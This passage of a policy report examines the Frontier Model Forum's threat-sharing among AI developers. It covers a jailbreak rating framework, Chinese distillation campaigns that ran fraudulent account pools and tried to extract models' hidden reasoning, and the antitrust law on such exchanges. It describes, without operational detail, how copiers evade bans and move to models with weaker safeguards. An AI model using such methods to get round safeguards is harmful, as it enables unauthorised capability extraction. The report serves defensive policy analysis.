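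The FMF's mandate included governments and civil society from the start, but neither had joined the exchange by May 2026. Meserole told Congress that policymakers had been relatively unaware of how advanced cyber capabilities were developing. Many developers have separate voluntary channels with the US government, so officials may know more than the public does. But through these channels officials learn only what each company chooses to tell them, and they do not get access to the exchange among the six developers.

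In its March 2025 brief on biological safety tests, the FMF proposed publishing some results, sharing others only with trusted expert networks, and keeping the rest private. A similar arrangement for threat information could give vetted researchers the description of an attack without the working jailbreak. The FMF would have to decide whom to trust, and outsiders might object to an industry body making that choice.

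Felstead considers the FMF useful for some information sharing, high-level principles and joint communication on policy, but expects direct cooperation between two developers to allow deeper technical work and binding commitments. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, tested each other's models in a 2025 pilot. Two companies can more easily agree on what each may see, and fewer people can leak it. A group is better suited to sharing a warning about an attacker who might use any service, because the sender does not know in advance which company needs it.

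The FMF has made some of its work on jailbreaks public. For example, *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes a draft method for rating jailbreaks that unlock dangerous cyber capabilities. The method has four scores, each from 0 to 3, which Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains as follows.

| Score | A jailbreak gets 0 if | A jailbreak gets 3 if |
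|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | It offers nothing beyond existing models or tools | The model performs about as well as one without safeguards |
| Capability scope | It works only for one specific action or target | It works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to guide the model | A novice can use it with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes great expense or special access | Anyone can look it up |

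The first two scores measure severity and the other two measure likelihood. Together they produce a rating from low to critical, and the capability gain score sets both a minimum and a maximum for that rating. A jailbreak that anyone can find and use may therefore rate low if it gives attackers no new capability.

A common scale could help recipients of a large jailbreak repository decide what to fix first, if different companies rate the same jailbreak similarly. The FMF still has to test whether they do, and it has asked for public comments by 21 December 2026. Researchers outside the FMF can use and criticise the scale, but they cannot see the repositories.

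### Plans to include other developers

In February 2026 the FMF said it intended to pilot voluntary sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. In May it was still working on the expansion. In June, Meserole named the same six members in testimony. As of 10 September, the FMF's publications list had no announcement of a pilot or a new member, though a pilot may have begun privately.

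According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, these three FMF members also plan to create a safety standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027. Common standards could make threat records easier to exchange, but the new body would also compete with the FMF for the members' time.

To become a full member of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a developer must be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, have a record of safety work, and intend to contribute to the FMF. The FMF's *Our mission* explains that its definition of a frontier model is deliberately broader than the current state of the art, and compares models with those in wide use for at least 12 months. A company somewhat behind the leaders could therefore meet the first condition.

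The safety condition may exclude developers with weak safeguards, whose models are attractive to attackers. A pilot could include some of them without offering full membership, because the sharing agreement is separate from membership. They would still have to accept limits on how they use the information, and current members would have to trust them to comply. The FMF could start by sharing jailbreaks that its members have already fixed, so that a leak would harm members less. The new participants could still test their own models for the same weaknesses.

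## Sharing on model copying: where security meets commercial interest

Outside reporting on the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) exchange has focused on distillation, the training of one AI model on another model's outputs. US developers and US security agencies accuse Chinese companies of distilling US models on a large scale. Distillation may spread dangerous capabilities and also helps rivals compete, so FMF members have both safety and commercial reasons to share information about it.

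### How distillation works

A developer that distils a model sends it many prompts, saves the answers, and trains another model to produce similar ones. Researchers call the first model the teacher and the second the student. The method is attractive because a teacher can produce good training data automatically. Helen Toner (2026) told US senators that the volume of such data strongly affects how advanced a model becomes.

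AI companies distil their own flagship models to make smaller, cheaper versions or to adapt them to fields such as the life sciences, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). Some also let outside developers distil their models for non-competing products. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* notes that distillation is widespread and not in itself illegal.

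Many models write out intermediate reasoning steps before they reply. These steps can be more useful for training a student model than the teacher's answers, because the student can learn from them how to reach an answer. US developers now hide or summarise this reasoning, so copiers look for ways to make the model reveal it.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* defines adversarial distillation as the systematic, unauthorised use of a model's outputs or reasoning to train, reproduce or improve another. Anthropic defines what it calls illicit distillation more narrowly, requiring that the campaign also be covert and on an industrial scale. A start-up that opened one account in its own name and trained a competing product on the answers, against the terms of service, could fall under OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's.

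### The accusations and the replies

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent the US House Select Committee on China a memo accusing the Chinese developer DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the capabilities of US labs and of finding new ways to evade OpenAI's defences, the Taipei Times (2026) reported. According to passages quoted by The News, accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached OpenAI's models through third-party routers that masked their origin, and employees had written code to collect outputs automatically. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters.

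Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the three companies used proxy services that resell it. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. None of the three had replied publicly or to media requests when TechInformed covered the accusations.

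By September, Anthropic had disrupted further campaigns by seven Chinese companies. Each daily average below is a September total divided by the length of its period, counting May to July as 92 days.

| Company | Exchanges, February account | Exchanges, September account | Daily average, September account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million, May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July | 250,000 |
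| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | Over 3.4 million in 17 days | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 in 20 days | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count given | – |
| SenseTime | – | No count given | – |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three companies accused in February, accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges in that account. In July its daily rate was about half of Alibaba's. But the number of exchanges does not measure how much a student model gained from them. In April, Bloomberg noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not yet provided evidence of how far Chinese progress depended on distillation.

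Moonshot denied in July that it had created its Kimi K3 model by distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. But two months later, the NSA, CISA and FBI alleged in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that Moonshot had trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. In talks with the US Commerce Department in July, Chinese officials called distillation a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, a US official told Reuters.

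### The exchange reported in April 2026

Bloomberg reported on 6 April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the FMF about distillation that broke their terms of service. OpenAI confirmed that it took part, but Google, Anthropic and the FMF declined to comment, so the account of Google's and Anthropic's participation rests on unnamed people familiar with the matter. The article, as carried by the Hindustan Times, does not describe the FMF's other members, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, as taking part.

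Unnamed sources also told Bloomberg that sharing remained limited because the companies were unsure what antitrust guidance allowed. An estimate that unauthorised distillation costs US labs billions of dollars in annual profit came from one anonymous person describing US officials' findings.

In February, before Bloomberg's report, Anthropic said it was passing technical indicators to other AI labs, cloud providers and authorities. In some cases, industry partners that had seen the same actors on their own services supported its conclusions about who was responsible. Anthropic did not name the partners or mention the FMF. OpenAI later confirmed that it had also shared its findings about a July campaign through the FMF channel and with government bodies.

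### Which traces help another developer

In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of generating 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. That is about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily match. A limit on each account's use would therefore catch few of the accounts. A copier can also make fewer requests per account by using several companies' models, so investigators have to look for what the accounts have in common.

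| Trace | Example from a published case | What a recipient could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details | DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods | Search for the same methods | Some cards belong to theft victims |
| Network addresses | Alibaba routed traffic through home internet connections | Find accounts run by the same reseller | Resellers also serve ordinary customers |
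| Timing | DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic | Look for accounts that act together | Legitimate automated software can look similar |
| Prompt patterns | Variations of one prompt arrived tens of thousands of times | Search for the same template | Copiers can reword it |
| Extraction technique | Operators got models to reveal hidden reasoning | Test its own service for the weakness | A leaked description could help other copiers |

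A prompt pattern can expose many accounts at once. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 requests with a telltale pattern from more than 4,000 users, or about four per user. It found a cluster of more than 15,000 users through related patterns, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. OpenAI attributed a core group to people associated with Moonshot but could not tell whether all the operators belonged to one actor.

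Network traces often lead to a reseller rather than to the company behind the copying. After Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another pool, where some accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic identified the companies partly from request metadata, which it traced to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This evidence is harder to share because it contains personal information.

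Zhipu's preparations for its GLM-5.3 model show why two developers might need to compare records. Zhipu wrote hacking challenges, asked another US developer's top model to solve them, and used a Claude model mainly to grade the answers. Anthropic says Zhipu first tried Claude Fable 5 but gave up because of its cyber safeguards, then chose the other two models because it considered their safeguards weaker. If one company strengthens its defences, its rivals may therefore need a warning that copiers could turn to their models.

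Developers may also have the same weakness. In early July, independent researchers recovered hidden reasoning from the services of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Tom's Hardware. After the companies acknowledged the report, the researchers' attacks no longer worked. Anthropic and OpenAI separately described similar attempts by Moonshot or people linked to it. A warning about such a flaw clearly fits the FMF agreement's category of vulnerabilities, whatever the attacker plans to do with the reasoning.

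Shared traces are less useful when a lab buys its training data. SenseTime bought conversations with Claude from vendors that had logged them through other services, so it needed no Claude account to get that data. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, calls this route "an elusive vector".

### Government action and published results

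In a memorandum on 23 April, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns (CNAS, 2026). In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible where distillation amounted to intellectual-property theft. By mid-October, the US had not put any Chinese company on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

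The security agencies' September advisory says DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai extracted data from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. It recommends that model providers, cloud platforms and resellers compare activity across their services. An exchange limited to Frontier Model Forum members would miss xAI's evidence about Grok.

The advisory supports much of what the companies had alleged, but part of its timeline cannot be right. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after that period ended and seven months after R1 came out.

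Anthropic and OpenAI have since reported better defences. Anthropic said in October that copiers were extracting 90–99% less of Claude's reasoning than before, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attacks that tried to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

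These are the companies' measurements of their own services. OpenAI says it shares indicators with other model providers, but neither company's figures separate the effect of shared information from that of new safeguards. The figures also don't show how many copiers, like Zhipu, moved to another service.

### Does model copying belong in a public safety agreement?

Fraudulent accounts count as threats under the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) agreement because they are a form of unauthorised access. It is less clear whether copying is one of the serious public risks that the exchange is meant for. The FMF argues that distillation can create such risks by letting malicious actors copy a model's capabilities without its safety measures.

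This argument works only if distillation passes on dangerous capabilities. Anthropic says its research found that a student model can gain dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about either subject, but it published no figures with this claim. OpenAI trained two copies of a student model on a teacher's programming and defensive cybersecurity work, giving one copy the exact reasoning and the other only summaries. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the copy with exact reasoning usually did better after initial training. After further training, it led only at the highest computing budget tested and did worse at lower ones.

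OpenAI's result gives mixed support for hiding exact reasoning. It does not measure the total benefit of copying, which would require a comparison with a student model that had learned nothing from the teacher.

The claim about missing safeguards is easier to accept. Some safeguards are separate programs that screen prompts and answers, and a student model cannot acquire these by imitating its teacher. A copier could build its own, but most Chinese labs release models that people can download and run without such screening. People could also run a model trained without distillation this way. Copying therefore adds to the danger only if it makes weakly protected models more capable, or makes them capable sooner.

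GLM-5.3 is the best public example of this risk. Anthropic says Zhipu targeted US models' cyber capabilities while developing it. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that a US government centre later judged it the most cyber-capable downloadable model so far. But this assessment doesn't measure how much of the model's ability came from distillation.

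Resellers use stolen cards and API keys to open or run accounts, which harms the owners whatever the accounts are for. This deception is a separate reason to tell other developers about the accounts, but it does not make the copied model dangerous. Fortune (2026) described a dispute over the line between fraud and standard industry practice. The September advisory blurs that line by including GPT-oss-20b among the models Moonshot distilled. OpenAI lets anyone download that model, so a copier does not need a fraudulent account to use it.

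The case against treating copying as a safety matter is that the most direct loss is revenue and the target is a competitor. OpenAI complained about free-riding. According to ASIS International, the White House memorandum warned of damage to the US market as well as stripped security protocols. Anthropic also used its February findings to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) objects that US labs are presenting a widely accepted technique as a national security threat.

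Anthropic says it has given up significant revenue by blocking those trying to copy its models. This is weak evidence of a safety motive, because a company might give up those sales to protect larger ones later. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* reports that Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 also send suspected distillation requests to an older model, as they do with dangerous requests in biology or cybersecurity. But unlike an answer about a pathogen, which can be dangerous on its own, an answer collected for distillation may be harmless until a developer trains on it with thousands of others.

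A commercial motive does not make a warning less useful, so the FMF would do better to judge each record by its content. The exchange should include stolen API keys, flaws that expose hidden reasoning, and campaigns aimed at hacking or biological capabilities, but not estimates of lost sales or guesses about a rival's next release. Sharing those estimates and guesses could also create problems under competition law.

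Campaigns that seek general coding or reasoning ability are the hardest to classify as a security or a commercial matter. If Anthropic is right that general reasoning brings dangerous capabilities with it, almost any large campaign against a frontier model is a safety concern. That would include one by a US start-up copying Claude, or by another FMF member. The labs that OpenAI and Anthropic named in these accounts are all Chinese, so the cases do not show whether members would share the same information about a US company.

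## What competition law allows rivals to tell each other

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share evidence of model copying even though they compete for the same customers. Uncertainty about what antitrust law allows has reportedly limited this sharing. US and EU law restrict information exchanges that help competitors coordinate, but neither bans all exchanges between competitors, and most threat information doesn't help them coordinate. Problems arise when companies include commercial details, such as customer numbers or launch dates, or make decisions together based on the information they share.

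### The US rules

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the oldest federal antitrust statute, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts have interpreted this to cover only unreasonable restraints. Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a company that independently changes its prices or drops a customer does not violate it.

Agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output are usually illegal *per se*, which means courts condemn them without examining their effects. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can respond by showing that it also benefits competition, for example by producing a better product. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less harmful arrangement would have achieved the same benefit.

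US courts normally judge exchanges of information between competitors under the rule of reason. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court noted that such exchanges can make a market more efficient, and that the main factors in judging them are the structure of the industry and the nature of the information. The structure of frontier AI counts against the developers, because a few large companies can coordinate more easily than many small ones. But they can share threat information, such as an attacker's network address, without revealing what they plan to charge, which counts in their favour.

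Public safety is a weaker defence than it sounds. In another case from 1978, a professional society had banned engineers from bidding against each other on price, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider an argument that competition itself was harmful. Developers can exchange attackers' addresses without relying on that argument, because they remain free to compete and their products become more secure. But they would depend on it almost entirely if they agreed to delay their models because rivalry was making everyone careless.

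The Department of Justice (DOJ) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) share federal antitrust enforcement, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also sue. Private plaintiffs bring most cases, as Felstead notes, and they can normally recover three times their losses. Reassurance from the DOJ and FTC therefore removes only part of a company's risk.

### The EU rules

Article 101 of the EU Treaty prohibits agreements between companies that may affect trade between member states and whose object or effect is to restrict competition. It also covers "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly replace competition with cooperation without reaching an agreement. If an arrangement is harmful by its nature, the European Commission can treat it as a restriction "by object" without having to prove its effects.

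This resembles the US *per se* rule, except that companies can defend the arrangement under Article 101(3) by proving that it improves products or promotes technical progress, that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, that every restriction is indispensable, and that substantial competition remains.

The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors devote a chapter to information exchange. Their examples of restrictions by object include exchanges about future prices, production capacity, future sales, and future product features that matter to consumers. Sharing information carries less risk if it is already public, is old, or combines several companies' figures so that nobody can work out any one company's. Companies can also confine sensitive material to a "clean team" of staff who take no commercial decisions.

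Under EU law, a single disclosure between rivals can be enough to break competition law. If a company receives a rival's plans and stays in the market, the Commission can presume that the company took those plans into account, unless it objected or reported the contact. An employee who receives a competitor's launch date by email should therefore reject it in writing and keep it from the people who set release schedules. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) do business in Europe, so a US exemption would not free them from these limits.

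### The 2014 statement and the 2015 Act

In April 2014 the DOJ and the FTC published a joint policy statement on sharing cyber threat information. Properly designed sharing was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, according to a legal analysis published on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles. The agencies meant technical material such as threat signatures and defensive measures, not prices, output, costs, customers or strategic plans. The statement describes how the agencies intend to use their powers and does not bind courts.

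Congress went further in December 2015 with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. Under the Act, private companies do not violate antitrust laws when they exchange a "cyber threat indicator" or "defensive measure" for cybersecurity purposes, or help each other prevent, investigate or mitigate a cybersecurity threat. The exemption also covers state antitrust laws that match the federal ones, according to a summary by PolicyRisk, a database of US legislation. The exemption therefore also blocks private lawsuits, which a policy statement can't do.

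Section 1507(e) of the same title of the US Code limits the exemption. Nothing in the Act permits companies to fix prices, allocate markets or engage in boycotts, or to exchange price or cost information, customer lists or information about future competitive planning.

In early December 2026 the Act was in force but due to expire on 11 December. Congress had originally set it to expire on 30 September 2025 and has since let it lapse twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). The current date comes from a stopgap funding bill (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 September (Mondaq, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*).

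The House has passed a longer extension in its annual defence bill. Section 1706 would keep the Act in force through 2035, and 35 business associations urged Congress in November to retain it, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The Senate had not begun to debate its own version. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reported that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, wants any long-term renewal to include a provision on speech.

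Congress could also use another stopgap. Talks in early December centred on funding the government into late March, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue*, but a funding bill would help only if it also extended the Act. If the Act lapses again, only exchanges that took place while it was in force will keep their protection, so a company that relies on the exemption has to check whether it applies on the day it sends each record.

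### Does a jailbreak threaten an information system?

The exemption depends on the meaning of "cybersecurity threat". The U.S. Code (2020) defines it as an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of such a system or the information on it. It excludes speech protected by the First Amendment and actions that only violate consumer terms of service.

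Some jailbreaks clearly meet this definition. An attacker might use one to make an AI agent reveal a user's private files, which harms the files' confidentiality. The jailbreak in the earlier hospital example also qualifies, because the attackers used it to break into the hospital's network.

A jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to make a biological weapon is harder to fit into this category. The attacker sends text to a computer system and receives text back, while the system keeps running and nobody's data changes. The danger is to people who may have no connection with the system.

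A developer could reasonably argue that the exemption covers it anyway. The U.S. Code (2024) includes "a method of defeating a security control" among cyber threat indicators, and a developer could describe the classifier that blocks questions about pathogens as a security control. Someone who gets past the classifier has used the system in a way the developer did not authorise, and has arguably damaged the system's security or integrity.

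However, the Act defines a security control as one that protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information, while a biological weapons classifier protects people outside the system. A developer could argue that the classifier keeps dangerous information in the model confidential, though much of that information may also be in textbooks and papers. The narrower reading, which excludes the classifier, fits the text better, so a company that relied on the exemption to share this kind of jailbreak would be taking a risk.

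Oddly, this means the exemption could cover the record of a universal jailbreak when a recipient uses it to block hacking, but not when the recipient uses it to block weapons advice. The exemption probably also excludes a finding that a developer's own model can carry out an intrusion, because the finding describes an ability that nobody has yet used in an attack. The FMF's agreement covers all of these records.

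The exemption covers model copying just as unevenly. Copying with stolen API keys easily qualifies. A copier who opens accounts in its own name and breaks only the terms of service is much harder to treat as a cybersecurity threat, although the exclusion for terms-of-service violations refers to *consumer* terms and may not cover a business contract. Attempts to extract a model's hidden reasoning fall between these two cases, because the developer tries to keep that reasoning confidential.

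Sharing a record that falls outside the exemption can still be legal. The ordinary competition rules apply, and under the rule of reason a warning about a weapons jailbreak should usually be lawful. But the companies can no longer be certain of getting a lawsuit dismissed early.

### Five exchanges under these rules

The table applies the rules to five things one developer might tell another. No court or agency has ruled on these examples, so the assessments are interpretations.

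| Exchange | 2015 exemption | Risk under Section 1 | Risk under Article 101 | Safer form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A malicious network address | Applies | Very low | Very low | Send it as it is |
| A jailbreak record | Depends on what the jailbreak unlocks | Low | Low | Leave out future product plans |
| Counts of matching accounts | Doubtful | Moderate if they reveal a company's size | Moderate to high if recent and specific to one company | Report a broad range, or only whether the indicator worked |
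| An unreleased model's capability result with its launch date | Does not apply to the date | Low for the result, high for the date | High for the date, moderate for the result | Send the result alone, to safety staff |
| A joint decision to cut off a named customer | Does not apply | High | High | Send the evidence and decide separately |

A jailbreak record can embarrass its sender without harming competition. A rival that used the record to win customers would be competing harder, which antitrust law does not forbid. The FMF's purpose limits address that use. Competition law becomes relevant if the recipients then agree on which requests all their models will refuse, because they would be jointly deciding a feature of their products.

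Reporting how many accounts a shared pattern flagged can reveal a company's size, though it looks like harmless feedback. In the earlier matching example, a payment pattern wrongly flagged 0.01% of innocent accounts, a rate the sender might know from its own service. If the recipient reports 1,000 false matches, the sender can divide 1,000 by 0.0001 and estimate that its rival has 10 million accounts. Monthly reports would also show how fast the rival was growing.

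FMF staff could collect the counts and return only a total. If only two companies contributed, each could subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's, but with six, each would learn only the other five's combined count. If the FMF passed on each company's figure, the exchange would be no safer than direct contact, because competitors can also coordinate through an intermediary.

Developers who are warned about an unreleased model's capabilities need the launch date to know how long they have to prepare. But a company that knows when a rival will launch can delay its own model without fear of losing customers, or time its launch to avoid competing with the rival's. The sender could instead describe the test and the result to other developers, and give the launch date only to a government agency or to defenders who don't compete with it.

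Rivals run the clearest legal risk when they jointly decide to cut off a customer, even one that has behaved badly. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress manufacturers had agreed not to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. The Supreme Court held that the manufacturers could not organise a boycott even if the copying was unlawful. AI developers who jointly banned a reseller because it helped others copy their models would be in a similar position.

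### Why each company should decide alone

Companies are free to choose their own customers, and several may ban the same attacker after receiving the same warning. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have needed facts that suggest an agreement, beyond parallel behaviour, to bring a case under Section 1. A company can protect itself by checking the warning against its own logs, applying its own rules and recording its reasons. The sender should describe what it found and how confident it is, without recommending a ban or asking what the recipient did.

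Separate decisions also protect innocent customers. Suppose each of six developers would wrongly ban an innocent customer in one case out of ten. A joint decision would shut that customer out of all six services 10% of the time, while six independent decisions would do so about once in a million cases. Real decisions would be less independent, because all six developers start from the same warning and may repeat its mistakes. But the customer would still have several chances of a correct review and could use another service in the meantime.

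An attacker may keep using one company's model for days after another has closed the attacker's accounts, while the slower company reviews the evidence. Developers can shorten this delay by sending better evidence sooner, and competition law does not prevent a company from suspending an account at once when its own logs support the warning.

### What US agencies have said since 2024

In 2000 DOJ and the FTC published general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. These included "safety zones", where the agencies would normally not challenge a collaboration. One zone covered companies with no more than 20% of the market between them, and another covered research collaborations that faced at least three independent competing efforts. Felstead doubts that either zone would have helped frontier developers much. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without replacing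 them.

By July 2026 the agencies were working on a new version, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, urged them to cover safety testing and some kinds of information sharing. In 2024 Brookings' *With AI we need both competition and safety* had already called on the agencies to clarify what collaboration on AI safety the law allows.

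The subject drew more attention in September 2026, after public calls to slow AI development. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies might use both to keep out new competitors. Stanley Woodward, then head of DOJ's Antitrust Division, said any frontier developer with a concern could get a meeting, and referred to the 2014 statement on cyber threats. DOJ was reportedly considering new guidance.

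Two former officials also opposed an exemption. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC until 2025, argued that existing laws cover dangerous products and contain no exception for AI. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Antitrust Division, said that legitimate collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. His statement suggests that threat sharing can be lawful, but he no longer speaks for DOJ and did not say which collaborations count as legitimate.

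There was no sign by mid-November that DOJ had issued the guidance. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), antitrust specialists were still debating on 17 November whether the agencies should issue it. Responsibility within DOJ may also change, because President Trump nominated Adam Candeub in July to lead the Antitrust Division, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). Candeub would not have to follow Woodward's approach.

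### Agreements to slow development

Much of the September debate concerned a different kind of cooperation. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow development of more capable models until safety research catches up. The chief executives of OpenAI and SpaceX supported the call the same day, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. Amodei proposed common capability checkpoints and suggested that developers could also coordinate limits on the computing power used for training.

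Plaintiffs filed *Buist v. Anthropic* six days later. They claim that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs will have to show an agreement. Executives' public endorsements of each other's proposals are some evidence of a common aim, but each executive could have reached the same view alone. Amodei acknowledged in his essay that some coordination would need government support, possibly including antitrust waivers, which suggests he did not consider it already settled or clearly lawful.

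Anthropic had earlier made a more conditional offer. Felstead recounts in Lawfare that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. A company takes much less commercial risk by slowing down when its rivals have promised to do so too than when it decides alone, and competition law is concerned with such promises.

A court could treat a bare agreement among developers to slow down as a restriction of output and condemn it *per se*. Holland & Knight contrasts such an agreement with joint investment in safety research by companies that set their own timetables. Threat sharing is closer to the joint research, since the companies exchange facts but each decide what to build and when to release it.

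The two can still overlap when a warning concerns a dangerous capability. Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023 that a developer pause when its model fails a test for such capabilities, and that other developers be notified and pause too. Felstead considers four legal forms of this scheme.

| What makes the other developers pause | Antitrust risk, following Felstead |
|---|---|
| Each decides for itself after the warning | Low, because there is no agreement |
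| They have signed a contract to pause | High, probably as a *per se* output restriction |
| Each has promised a shared independent auditor to pause when told | Still substantial, though objective tests might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason |
| A law requires them to pause | None under US antitrust law |

The risk depends on what the recipients have promised to do about the warning, which could be worded identically in all four cases. The FMF can therefore pass on capability findings with little risk as long as its members do not commit to pausing when they receive one.

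A shared forum also creates evidence. If the notes of a meeting about jailbreaks showed that participants had also discussed release schedules, lawyers in a case like *Buist* could use the notes to support their claim of an agreement. Developers should keep discussions of pacing out of the threat exchange, have separate staff handle each if possible, and have a lawyer review the agenda.

### Exemption, guidance or existing law

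Felstead supports an exemption modelled on the 2015 Act. The Law Reform Institute, a US group that drafts legislation, has written one. It would protect companies when they exchange "information or assistance relating to a frontier model risk" to prevent, investigate or mitigate that risk. DOJ and the FTC could still go to court to stop anticompetitive conduct. Such a law would plainly cover sharing information about a jailbreak that gets a model to give weapons advice, and it would protect companies from private lawsuits, which no agency can prevent.

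His main argument is that uncertainty discourages useful cooperation even when it is probably legal. He wrote in Lawfare that the mere perception of possible enforcement can deter cautious companies. The Bloomberg report on model copying supports this, but cites only unnamed sources for it, and companies that want an exemption have an interest in saying they need one. Existing law did not stop the FMF's six members from signing their agreement, but the signing does not show what their lawyers told them to leave out.

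Opponents of an exemption worry mainly that it would protect more than threat sharing. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The standfirst to *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse". Most of the specialists on the Chamber of Commerce's panel resisted a formal exemption, and one pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Several would still welcome agency guidance, which is easier to change than a statute.

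The Law Reform Institute's draft gives the critics some support, because "assistance" in "mitigating" a frontier model risk could include an agreement to stop training dangerous models, and only the two federal agencies could challenge such an agreement. A narrower law would list what companies may exchange, such as misuse indicators, jailbreaks and capability findings, and would keep the 2015 Act's exclusions for boycotts and competitive planning.

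Congress could do much of this by amending the 2015 Act so that "security control" includes safeguards against dangerous AI outputs. The House bill adds a definition of AI to the Act, but MeriTalk describes no such change. The Act's renewal is already stuck in the Senate, though, and another disputed provision could delay it further.

The view that existing law is enough is convincing for malicious network addresses and hacking jailbreaks, as long as the 2015 Act remains in force. It is less convincing for weapons jailbreaks and capability findings, where companies have to rely on the rule of reason and general statements by officials. Clear guidance would remove most of this legal uncertainty without a new exemption.

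Developers also have options that need no new law or policy. Miller writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they have more room for collective safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must judge qualifying joint research by the rule of reason. If the participants notify the agencies, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses instead of three times that amount. The FMF's joint work on testing might qualify. Simply exchanging warnings about attackers is harder to describe as joint research, and the statute excludes exchanges of sales or pricing information that the research does not reasonably require.

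### Business review letters

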